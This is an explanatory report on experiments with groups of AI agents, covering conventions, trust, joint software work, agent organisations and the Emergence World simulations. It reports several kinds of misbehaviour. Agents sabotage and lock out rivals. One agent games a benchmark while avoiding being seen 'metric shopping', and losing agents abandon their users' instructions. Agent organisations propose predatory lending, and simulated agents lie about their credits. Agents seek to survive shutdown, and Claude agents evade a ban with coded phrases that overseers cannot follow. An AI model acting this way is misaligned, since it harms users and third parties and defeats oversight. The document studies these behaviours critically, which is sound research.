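Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the losing letter. In experiments with people, such a minority could change a convention once it made up about 25% of the group. Among agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and which letter the group had adopted. Some Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the weaker letter without any minority.

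Critics have objected that these results look the same as data leakage, in which models repeat what they read about such experiments in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) cites the collective bias and the tipping points in response. The bias is the stronger evidence, because published accounts of the game give no reason for groups to favour M over Q, whereas a model could have read about tipping points. For predicting what a group of agents will do, whether the behaviour persists in new settings matters more than its origin.

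### How large a group can agree

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed even the reward for matching. Each agent supports one of two meaningless options. One agent at a time sees a list of what all the others support and chooses again, with no memory of earlier choices. Suppose that N₊ of the N agents support the first option and N₋ the second, and let m = (N₊ − N₋)/N. For nearly all the models, the chance that an agent chooses the first option is close to

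P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. If 60 of 100 agents support the first option, m is 0.2, and an agent with β = 1 chooses that option with a probability of about 60%, so the majority tends to stay the same size. With β = 3, the probability is 77%, and the majority grows. When β is below 1, the majority shrinks and the group remains divided. The same equation describes how atoms line up in a simple model of a magnet.

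Complete agreement requires a stronger force in a larger group. When nearly everyone supports one option, each choice still goes the other way with a probability of about e^(−2β). If all N agents choose once, about N × e^(−2β) of them dissent, and this number is below one only if

β > ½ ln N.

With β = 3, a group of 100 has about 0.25 dissenters on average, and a group of 1,000 has about 2.5. The smaller group can therefore reach full agreement quickly, while the larger one will almost always contain someone who disagrees. For most models, β also falls as the group grows. The critical group size is the N at which β drops to ½ ln N. Beyond that size, the expected time to full agreement rises exponentially.

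De Marzo and colleagues estimate a critical size of about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well below its critical size at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test usually had larger critical sizes. The models did about equally well on simple counting tasks whatever the length of the list, so miscounting does not seem to explain the limits.

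Ashery and colleagues found no such limit in groups of up to 200, probably because each agent saw only its own last five meetings, whatever the group's size. The critical size therefore depends on both the model and the experimental setup. The names of the options also affect the results. When the options were "yes" and "no", models preferred "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted.

De Marzo and colleagues compare their results with Dunbar's number, an estimate that people can maintain about 200 relationships, but the agents only had to read a list, not maintain relationships. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, adds that the experiment did not test whether agents can divide up work or resist a majority that is wrong. De Marzo told Öz that the results show a basic ingredient of coordination, not that agents can already do complex tasks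 together.

### Liars and lone witnesses

Following the majority does no harm when the options are equally good, but when one is better, the group needs to know whose information to believe. Anthropic tested two ways this can go wrong.

In the first test, an agent makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it cannot see. It relies on four scripted scouts, who each report on part of that world. One scout lies at a fixed rate, and the agent is not warned that a source may be unreliable. Because the reports overlap, the liar eventually contradicts the honest scouts. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%.

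The second test uses a hidden profile, a set-up from research on human groups. In a hidden profile, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice. Suppose four agents must hire one of two candidates. All four know the same three strengths of candidate A, and each also knows one strength of candidate B that the others don't. Each agent prefers A because it knows more of A's strengths, but if the agents pool what they know, they can see that B has four strengths and A has three.

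Anthropic ran 400 such episodes per model with groups of four agents, which discussed the options and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, but groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. If the agents had voted by coin toss, the better option would have won a majority in 31%. Discussion helped most of the models little, and some groups did worse than chance because the shared facts misled them.

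Making agents more or less trusting cannot solve both problems. Consider a simplified case in which one member contradicts what the rest of the group seems to know. In the hidden-profile test the lone member is right, and in the scout test the lone member is lying. An agent that believes lone members with a fixed probability t, whoever they are, chooses correctly with probability t in the first case and 1 − t in the second. If the two cases are equally common, its average is

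½t + ½(1 − t) = ½,

whatever the value of t. To do better, the agent has to trust some sources more than others. Mythos 5 did best on both tests, so improving on one does not have to make the other worse.

The hidden profile is harder in one respect. By design, only one member knows each decisive fact, so no other member can confirm it, whereas an agent can expose the lying scout by comparing overlapping reports. More trust also does not help if a member never mentions its fact. The final vote does not show whether members withheld facts or others ignored them.

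People often handle such cases through institutions. Anthropic gives the example of courts, which discount testimony from people with something to gain but still protect a lone witness. Reputation also lets people check a source's past claims when they cannot check the present one. An agent that loses its memory after each task has no record of others' past claims unless its scaffold stores one.

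## Experiments with groups on software work and other joint tasks

A game fixes the possible moves and their payoffs in advance, but agents on a software project also have to decide what needs doing, who will do it and how the pieces fit together. Anthropic studied this kind of work in the same August 2026 report as the pricing and hidden-profile tests, using only its own models. The work gets harder the more the agents depend on one another, and the easiest case is a search they could have done separately.

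### Searching for flaws

Forty-five agents looked for vulnerabilities (flaws an attacker could exploit) in 15 open-source software projects. They had identical instructions and a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were genuine and new. For comparison, Anthropic had independent agents search assigned parts of the code.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 vulnerabilities in a run of 27 million tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes), while the independent agents found 21 with 6.5 million. The group found about three times as many per million tokens, 9.9 compared with 3.2.

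But the independent agents were told to search only each project's core directories, while the group could search anywhere. About half of the group's finds came from outside the core. The remaining 133 or so come to 4.9 per million tokens, even if all 27 million tokens are counted, and Anthropic judges the two methods comparable on this measure. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find. The group also built its own tools, and its members specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which may also have helped. Measuring the forum's contribution would require a run of 45 agents that could search anywhere but could not communicate, and Anthropic reports no such run.

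The two searches had only 12 finds in common, so Anthropic calls them largely complementary. This is a little generous, because the overlap could not have exceeded 21, and the group had found more than half of what the independent agents found. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two searches had sampled the core at random, it would contain about

133 × 21 / 12 ≈ 233 vulnerabilities,

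of which 142 had turned up in at least one search. The true number is probably higher, since copies of one model tend to notice the same flaws, which inflates the overlap.

### Building a game together

Agents building a large program can break each other's changes, whereas an agent that misses a flaw during a search doesn't affect what the others find. Anthropic gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game that people could play in a browser. Some groups were told to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had one agent as chief executive. The setup made little difference, and all the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and rules that were very hard to learn.

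Anthropic used two measures of how the agents worked together. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal to add it to the shared version of the program. One measure, the merged share, is the fraction of these proposed changes that had been added by the end.

Code sharing measures how much an agent works in files that others also write. For each file, Anthropic takes the proportion that other agents wrote. It then averages over the agent's files, giving more weight to those of which the agent wrote a larger proportion. If s is the agent's own share of a file, the description corresponds to

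code sharing = Σ s(1 − s) / Σ s, summing over its files.

Suppose an agent wrote 90% of the online shop's delivery file and 10% of its checkout file. Its score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. An agent that wrote 20% of each file scores 0.8, and one that works only in files nobody else touches scores 0. The formula doesn't include file length, so a ten-line settings file can count as much as the main program.

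Groups of 80 agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests, respectively, but closed few of them. The agents changed the same files, their pull requests conflicted, and they abandoned the work. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they avoided conflicts by hardly working together, and the typical agent wrote nearly all of the code in its own files. Only the Claude Sonnet 5 agents merged most of their work while sharing a relatively large amount of code, though the amount was still low in absolute terms.

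Giving each programmer separate files is ordinary good practice, so a low sharing score is not a fault in itself. It becomes a fault when the parts have to work together and nobody has worked on connecting them. Neither measure shows whether the parts work together. Eighty agents could, for example, merge everything they wrote and still have an unplayable game.

### Many agents, one choice

In an early version of the game experiment, 30 agents started at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work on the program, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". If the agents chose independently, each agent's chance of picking that name was between 42% and 75%. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

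A forum does not necessarily prevent this. When Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, more than half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by simulating light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects could have compared notes, but they still ran into similar failures.

Two branches with one name are a nuisance, but in the job queue described earlier, the same tendency stopped nearly all work. Only about one request in 20,500 got through. Thirty programs, each sending 30 requests a second, would have sent all the requests in 45 minutes, compared with 22 hours for one program.

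Both problems have simple technical remedies. An agent can add its own number to a branch name, and it can wait a random time before trying again, as senders on computer networks have long done. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on common rules, which would work only if they were willing to use it. Anthropic also expects agents in the outside world to vary more than these did, because they will have different histories and will not all run on Claude.

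### Two requests for the same code

Agents with different owners may not know about each other. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave two agents separate requests for one program. Its benchmark, ParallACT, has 155 such pairs of requests. In the 85 contradictory pairs, the obvious solutions change the same code in incompatible ways, although a single program can satisfy both requests. In the 70 complementary pairs, the two halves of the program must connect correctly. For example, if one half passes a list, the other must accept a list rather than a table.

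The table shows how often the final program met both requests. Claude Opus 4.8 attempted 85 of the 155 pairs. The other columns average six combinations of an open-weight model and a scaffold, each tested on all 155 pairs.

| | Opus 4.8, contradictory | Opus 4.8, complementary | Open models, contradictory | Open models, complementary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent has both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
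| Second agent starts when the first has finished | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Both at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Both at once, each knows of the other | 26% | 60% | 19% | 58% |
| Both at once, with messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |

One agent given both requests usually succeeded, so most of the tasks were within the models' ability. When two agents worked simultaneously on contradictory pairs of requests, 58% of the failures involved two halves that each passed their own tests but could not be combined. Messages between the agents helped little. The agents usually discussed the right part of the code, but they read messages late or not at all, and sometimes each left the merging to the other.

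Taking turns recovered most of the loss and used about the same number of tokens, because the second agent could see the first one's code. But taking turns would be slow for hundreds of agents, and the second agent may overwrite the first one's work, as it did in 23% of the hand-offs on contradictory pairs. Across the sequential runs, the first request worked in 37% of runs with overwriting and 73% of runs without it.

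Showing the second agent the edit history doubled overwriting, from 15% to 30% of hand-offs. Judging by the transcripts, an agent that sees who made an edit often compares it with the request it was given itself and replaces the edit as a failed attempt. Without the history, the agent sometimes accepts the same code as part of the program and builds on it. Giving an agent more information about a colleague can therefore reduce cooperation if the information leaves out what the colleague was trying to do.

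### Orders that cannot all be carried out

Every ParallACT pair has a solution that satisfies both owners, but no such solution exists in the experiment mentioned earlier, in which agents were told to convert one codebase to different programming languages. Anthropic ran that experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, with 120 episodes per model. In each episode, three copies of one model had four hours, and they did not know about one another at the start.

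All the models quickly concluded that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage the others' work. Anthropic classified a conflict as ending by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one gave up, and by truce when all agreed on a settlement. Some conflicts had not ended when time ran out.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all. With 120 episodes, the 95% interval for Mythos 5 is about 94% to over 99%, but it applies only to this situation.

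In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others were following orders too. They removed their harmful code, apologised in notes left with the program and asked a person to decide. The two older models repeatedly failed to consider what the others might be trying to do, so they treated each setback as a reason to escalate.

Before these endings, models of the Mythos class often succeeded in locking the other agents out, which is evidence against the idea that restraint grows with capability. The endings alone would suggest that it does, since Mythos 5 is one of the most capable models tested. Some of the models that locked others out then reversed the lockout and made peace. Anthropic classifies such an episode as a truce, though an owner whose agent lost access for an hour might classify it differently.

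A model that is better at software work can take control of a server sooner and hold it more securely, but it may not be more restrained. To hold back, it has to suspect that its rival has a legitimate order and treat that as a reason to stop. Training a model to overcome obstacles makes it better at taking control but may make it less likely to hold back, because another agent's work looks like one more obstacle. The experiment cannot isolate this effect, since the models also differ in age and in how Anthropic trained them.

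Users would not always want a truce, either. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents held a tournament to see which programming language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust looked for tests that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be seen "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and gave up their users' instructions, settling a question that was for the users to decide.

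### Organisations that serve the client too well

In the studies above, failures mostly hurt the agents' own users. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied tasks in which benefiting the user could harm someone else. They compared single agents with organisations of agents that have different roles, communicate and share a goal.

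Ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, modelled on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies or individuals. Agents with roles such as research director and web-search intern exchanged emails, and one of them wrote the final proposal. AI judges scored the proposal for business value and ethics, using a rubric adapted from Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. In the other two tasks, a team of agents wrote software that recommends news articles or decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers could count the misleading articles and missed sepsis cases directly.

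Across the 12 tasks, organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents had higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from lending, and its most profitable customers were often poor households that kept refinancing. One agent working alone refused to target them and proposed financial education instead, scoring 2 out of 7 for business and 7 for ethics. One organisation recommended finding customers through low-income postcodes and preparing documents to defend the practice to regulators, and it scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

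The two results partly overlap because the researchers chose tasks in which business goals conflict with ethical ones, so a system that does better on one will usually do worse on the other. The study shows that organisations balance the two differently, which is a narrower finding than that they are better at business and also worse at ethics.

Refusals account for about 22% of the gap in the consulting tasks, because single agents refused more often and a refusal earns a high ethics score. Excluding refusals reduced the gap from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the seven-point scale. Single agents also scored higher when people who did not know the source of 74 proposals rated what would happen if a company carried them out. They averaged 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for organisations, so the difference was not only in how carefully the proposals were worded. Only one person rated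 each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists.

The gap depends heavily on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, the loss in ethics score shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the consulting tasks and from 0.15 to 0.01 on the sepsis task, but it stayed at 0.14 on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for the two GPT models they tested. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, and GPT-5 Mini often misformatted its emails. An earlier workshop version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, claimed that the effect held across all settings. The "can be" in the revised title fits these results better.

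### Was it diffusion of responsibility?

In psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that a person who would act if alone fails to act when others could. Shen and colleagues suggest that something similar happens among agents, but their transcripts also support simpler explanations.

Splitting up a task can lose information. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, dropped ethical limits that their instructions did not repeat. Agents in the consultancy also ignored colleagues who raised concerns and then stopped emailing them. Ordinary miscoordination may be enough to explain the worst news recommender described in the study. One agent documented the aim of limiting misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked misleading articles higher. Misleading articles made up 88% of the recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent.

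Several of the same researchers tested the idea more directly. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the two software tasks to five Claude models, working either alone or as a team of one manager and eight programmers. In the sepsis task, treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. The program should catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, it has to treat at least 27, so even a perfect program costs

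(27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

The agents therefore had to choose which goal to miss. Mythos Preview's detection rate for sepsis cases was 59 percentage points lower in teams than when the model worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a team's behaviour on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour on another, even with the same model.

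Srinivasan and colleagues then had an AI judge read the transcripts and record whether any agent did each of three things: test the whole program, discover harm, and try to fix it. If diffusion of responsibility explains the gap, teams and single agents that did the same of these things should have similar safety scores. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the ordinary team, averaged over the models, before and after statistically adjusting for the three behaviours.

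| | Sepsis, before | Sepsis, after | News, before | News, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 12.4 | 10.4 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage on the sepsis task, but for only 16% on the news task, where the effect was not statistically significant. The 84% is not a causal estimate, because the researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but not the behaviours. Nearly two thirds of that 84% came with the last behaviour, attempting a fix. An agent that tries to fix missed sepsis cases is trying to raise the score being measured, so a strong association is expected. The judge also knew each run's final result, although it had to quote evidence for every label.

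The changes to the teams are better evidence, because the researchers made them on purpose. A safety lead was one programmer with responsibility for the whole system and permission to change any file. The document, written by the manager, stated the safety requirements for everyone. The safety lead and the document together worked most reliably. Group chats and reviews did not work reliably, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. An AI reviewer in Vaid's study did catch nearly every cheat, perhaps because each cheat was visible in the code under review, whereas a dangerous sepsis program may consist of eight modules that all look sound.

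Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task. A psychologist might expect this, since a duty that everybody has is easy to leave to someone else. But the lead may also have helped for the simpler reason that one agent could again see the whole problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 teams had almost no deficit on the sepsis task, yet a lead still raised their score by 16 points, so appointing one does more than make up the team's deficit.

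Srinivasan and colleagues note that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that freely rewrites other people's modules is dangerous too. An agent may ignore a fault because it expects a colleague to deal with it, or because its instructions cover only one module. A researcher could tell these two causes apart by giving a lone agent the same narrow instructions. If it ignored the fault just as often, the instructions would explain the behaviour, and "diffusion of responsibility" would be the wrong name for it. Neither study reports that comparison.

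## Simulated societies of agents

The agents that wrote the sepsis program had an assignment, and the researchers could count the cases the program missed. In an open-ended simulation, agents have homes, needs and neighbours but no task to finish. Researchers start the simulation, leave it running for days and record what happens. They may see slow changes that a four-hour experiment would miss, but they give up much of the control that made the earlier experiments interpretable.

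### How to build a town

The best-known early example is *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford and Google. Twenty-five agents lived in a small virtual town, each with a short biography and a growing list of everything it had observed. The list soon became too long for the model to read at every step, so the software selected the memories with the highest

score = recency + importance + relevance,

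where each term runs from 0 to 1. If a neighbour asks about the weekend, yesterday's party invitation might score 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.9 = 2.2 and this morning's breakfast 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the agent talks about the party. Now and then, agents also drew general conclusions from their memories and stored those too. Park and colleagues gave one agent the wish to hold a Valentine's Day party. Word spread from agent to agent, and five guests came.

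Later simulated towns were larger. In 2024, the start-up Altera put more than a thousand agents into the video game Minecraft, where they took up different occupations and set up markets, according to DeepTech's *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？* (2026).

Concordia, a toolkit that Google DeepMind released in 2023, lets researchers build simulations without programming a whole town. They assemble each agent from components, such as a memory or a plan. A "game master", usually also a language model, reads what each agent tries to do and decides what happens, as in a tabletop role-playing game. Agents can therefore attempt anything they can describe. But a different game master might decide differently, so the results depend partly on its judgement.

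### Simulating people and studying agents

Park and colleagues wanted agents that behave believably like people, and they asked human judges how believable the agents' answers were. A city might use a simulated town of such agents to try out a bus timetable, but this would be useful only if the agents travelled as real commuters do. The city would have to check that against data about people.

Other researchers want to know what the agents themselves do when left alone for two weeks. They need the results to hold for deployed agents, but not for people. A simulated town can be a good model of people and a poor model of deployed agents, or the reverse.

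A simulation of people should show how the character would behave, not how the model would, but in a study of the agents themselves, a strong character makes it hard to tell whether the model or the script produced an action. Emergence World, the largest recent example of such a study, still has much in common with simulations of people. Its agents have names, personalities and professions, and they can hug, flirt and throw punches.

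### Five worlds with the same ten characters

Emergence AI, a New York company that builds agents for businesses, published its first study in May 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a town with more than 40 locations, New York's weather, live news and over 120 tools. Some tools work only in certain places, so agents have to go to the town hall to vote. Each agent has a profession, a log of events, a diary and a list of its relationships.

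An agent's energy falls constantly, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Agents start with three credits and can win more every few days if the others vote for their achievements. They can also ask one another for credits or steal them. The rules forbid theft, violence, arson and deception, but the software allows them. If 70% of the agents agree, they can change the constitution or remove an agent permanently.

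The same ten characters lived in each of five worlds for 15 days. In four worlds, a single model ran all the agents, with a different model in each world. The fifth world mixed the four models. The table combines figures from Akkil and colleagues with those in *EMERGENCE WORLD*, Emergence AI's own summary. "Crimes" are successful punches, thefts and arsons.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | Articles added to the constitution |
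|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332, with 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Fewer, with 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, all dead in about 4 days | 183 | Few | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, all dead within 7 days | 2 | None | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 or 237 | Most, with about 55% in favour | 15 |

Emergence AI reports 352 crimes in the mixed world, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237. The paper also lists 28 arsons for one agent, Flora, in one part of the text and 56 in another. The general picture may still be right, but the exact figures for this world are not reliable until the company explains the discrepancies.

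Crime totals can also mislead because the worlds lasted for different lengths of time. Grok's 183 crimes in four days and Gemini's 683 in fifteen both come to about 46 a day. Yet all the Gemini agents survived, because an agent dies only when it runs out of energy or the others vote to remove it. The GPT-5-mini agents committed only two crimes but died because they failed to do what kept them alive. In the mixed world, crime levelled off at around the time seven agents died, so this is poor evidence that the group had learned restraint.

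The Claude world had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Agents told several others that they had no credits and would shut down, when payment records showed they had unspent credits. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages in the Claude world, compared with 3 in the Gemini world and 4 in the Grok world. These figures count a lie sent to five agents five times, so there were far fewer separate episodes. In the mixed world, an automated judge flagged 28 messages as deception, but checks against the records confirmed only 12 as lies. Another 7 were false alarms, and 9 could not be checked.

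### What the rules and roles encouraged

Few of the crimes in the Gemini world were thefts, although theft is an obvious way to survive in this town. A thief takes all of a victim's credits, up to ten, while an honest agent may wait days for a grant. Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* reports 111 arsons and 507 acts of physical violence in that world, which leaves at most 65 thefts among the 683 crimes.

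The rule that agents must also maintain their "influence" may explain more. Their instructions list punching and intimidating others among the ways to raise it, then add that physical violence is criminal. Agents can also raise it by writing a good blog post or hugging someone, so the rule doesn't force them to fight. A researcher could test its effect by removing punches from the list and rerunning the Gemini world.

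Some professions also invite conflict. The conflict mediator is told to "manufacture productive conflict", through physical confrontations if necessary, and the intelligence specialist is told to take what it can. These two had the first recorded fight in the Grok world. The same characters never fought in the Claude world, so the script alone does not produce violence. The experiment compares how different models respond to a script that encourages violence, not how violent they are in general.

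The word "arson" is part of this script. In the simulation, it means calling a tool that closes a building for four hours. According to the tool's description, agents should use it only if their character is "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Running the same world with a tool called "close building" would show how much the dramatic wording affects the agents' behaviour. Outside the simulation, the word suggests real damage. OECD's *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents and hazards, lists arson, theft and violence among the agents' harmful behaviours.

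Emergence AI also describes a "self-termination", in which an agent called Mira cast the deciding vote for its own removal and wrote in its diary that this was its last act of agency. A model trained on thousands of novels could write this ending for a character without itself having any wish to stop running.

### Why ten agents can count as one observation

In the Grok world, one punch led to another, and within 90 minutes a third agent had joined in with a theft. The ten agents therefore do not provide ten independent measurements of Grok. If ρ is the correlation between the conduct of two agents in the same world, n agents carry about as much information as

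n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten agents count as ten if ρ is 0, as 1.8 if ρ is 0.5, and as one if ρ is 1. A single world per model gives no way to estimate ρ, because it cannot show how much worlds running the same model differ.

Suppose all models are equally violent and any world has a 50% chance of turning violent, depending on whether a fight breaks out on the first day. Four worlds, one per model, would then all turn out alike only 12.5% of the time. In the other 87.5% of cases, researchers would see a difference between the models that does not exist.

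Emergence AI ran each configuration several times and reports that the overall outcome was consistent, although the numbers varied. But it published detailed results for only one run per world, which it chose as representative, and it does not say how many runs it did. Akkil and colleagues say that their observations are illustrations and that they make no statistical claims about which model is better.

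The mixed world shows why this caution is needed. Emergence AI writes that Claude agents, which were peaceful by themselves, adopted intimidation and theft when placed among other models and may have learned unsafe norms from them. The paper attributes all the intimidation and theft to one agent, Kade, which made one threat and stole twice in 4,122 actions, each time against Flora, which had burned Kade's home twice. At that rate, Kade would be expected to commit 1.3 such acts in its 1,826 actions in the Claude world, with about a 26% chance of committing none. The other nine Claude agents there committed none either, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But nobody had burned down their homes there, so Kade may have been retaliating in the mixed world without having learned any new norm.

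Grok agents changed in the opposite direction. Crimes made up 4.6% of their actions when they lived only with other Grok agents, but 0.4% in the mixed world. Akkil and colleagues suggest that peaceful neighbours restrained them. However, the three Grok agents in the mixed world held only three of the ten professions, and a Gemini agent was the conflict mediator.

### What a replication would need

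A replication would run many worlds per model and treat each world as one result. Suppose all of one model's worlds collapse and none of another's do. If the models did not actually differ, a split this complete would occur by chance 10% of the time with three worlds per model and 3% with four. Five conditions make ten pairs to compare, which raises the odds that at least one pair splits by chance, so six worlds per condition would be safer. Smaller differences require far more worlds. A researcher needs about 23 per model to reliably detect a difference between collapse rates of 80% and 40%.

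The researchers would also have to decide in advance what counts as collapse, publish every run and rotate the models through the professions. They could replay the same news in each world, since the platform lets them switch off live feeds. The experiment would take a lot of computation. GeekWeek's *Maszyny zaczęły mówić własnym szyfrem* reports that the eight worlds of the company's second study used almost 50 billion tokens. At that rate, 46 worlds would use nearly 290 billion.

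An experiment that needs less computation could start from a saved world, as Cahyono did with pairs of colluding agents. Researchers could copy the mixed world just before Flora first burned Kade's home, then let the fire happen in twenty copies and block it in twenty others. The difference in Kade's later conduct between the two groups would measure the fire's effect, though only in a world with that history.

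### The second study and its jargon

Emergence released results from Emergence World 2 in September 2026. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) describes seven identical worlds that ran for 16 days. The company introduced shocks into these worlds, such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. When agents believed people might end the experiment, they explored ways to survive. A comparison with matching worlds without the shocks would show how much of this behaviour the shocks caused.

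La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* reports on eight worlds, seven with a single model each and one with a mix of models. The models were newer than those in the May study, but the Grok world again died out on the fourth day. This is the closest thing to a published replication, although the same company ran both studies on the same platform.

The agents' language received most of the attention. In one world, the phrase "ledger remembers who" became a warning that the group would remember past actions, and agents used it almost 5,000 times. GPT-5.5 agents used "clean null" to mean that they had checked for a signal and found none. According to La Nación, the share of messages that the researchers could not understand reached almost 55% in the Gemini world, 50% in the GPT world and over 40% in the Claude world, but mostly stayed below 5% in the Qwen and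 Mistral worlds.

Groups can develop jargon without intending to hide anything. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, notes that researchers have studied this process for twenty years in simple models, groups of people and language models, including in the naming game described earlier. The linguist Niall Curry suggested to the Guardian that abbreviations shorten text and so reduce computing costs. This explanation fits the GPT-5.5 agents, which shortened their messages and dropped grammar, better than the Gemini agents, whose messages GeekWeek describes as overloaded with technical terms.

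The percentages also need a baseline, because anyone who opened a hospital's internal messages after two weeks would find many of them baffling too. A fairer test would give readers the earlier conversation and a glossary, then measure how much they still could not follow.

Satya Nitta, Emergence's co-founder, makes the stronger claim that there is clear evidence of agents trying to be less transparent. Exame's *Agentes de IA passam a se comunicar em 'língua própria'* (2026), which reports his comment to Science, notes that the study has not been peer reviewed. The best evidence comes from a simulated world of Claude agents. The agents found that contact with people outside the simulation helped their economy grow, according to AGI's *Gli agenti IA si inventano un linguaggio e un gergo tutto loro* (2026), which cites a report in El País. After the system enforced a ban on this, they stopped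 using the word "contact", switched to coded phrases and kept pursuing the same goal.

If this account is accurate, the agents knowingly evaded a rule. It is less certain that they were hiding from people, because they may have dropped the word only after messages containing it failed. Researchers could separate the two explanations by enforcing the ban with and without a word filter, and by telling only some groups that people read their messages. Even if the agents were hiding from people, that would not explain "clean null", which concealed nothing. AGI adds that the experiment does not show that agents deliberately created a secret language to exclude people.

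Nitta's broader point holds even if the agents do not intend to conceal anything. A supervisor who can read every message but understands only half of them cannot supervise the group well.

### The remedy Emergence proposes

Emergence has a commercial interest in how people read these results. It sells agents to businesses, and Nitta argues that agents need a separate safety layer based on formal verification, meaning mathematical proof that a system cannot break certain rules. He told Verdict that no amount of model-level guardrails could keep such agents predictable over time. Akkil and colleagues' paper on the same study makes a much weaker claim. However, the company released its prompts and logs for the runs it reported, so outsiders can check its account.

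The first study did not compare worlds with and without such a layer. A simple software lock on the arson tool would have prevented all 111 arsons in the Gemini world, and proof that the lock always holds would be valuable where a mistake would do serious harm. But a lock on tools would not have stopped the Claude agents' 18 false pleas for credits, because these were ordinary messages. To stop them, the software would have to recognise a claim about money in free text and check it against the sender's balance. A proof about the tools does not guarantee that the software will recognise every such claim.

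## Field trials and records of everyday use

A field trial places agents among real people, often with real email accounts or real money, whereas a simulated town exists only in software. Researchers still choose the agents and their goals. Records of everyday use come from ordinary work that nobody staged, such as a programmer fixing a bug with an agent while the company that supplies it keeps a log. These records cover millions of actions but give little detail about each, while field trials usually show a few agents in detail.

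### Six agents and twenty researchers

In February 2026, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, files, a lasting memory and access to a chat server (*Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that connects a model to messaging services and keeps it running around the clock. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had an isolated machine, where it could run commands freely and rewrite its own instructions. Every agent had an owner, but for two weeks twenty AI researchers could also talk to the agents, and the team encouraged the researchers to try to break the systems.

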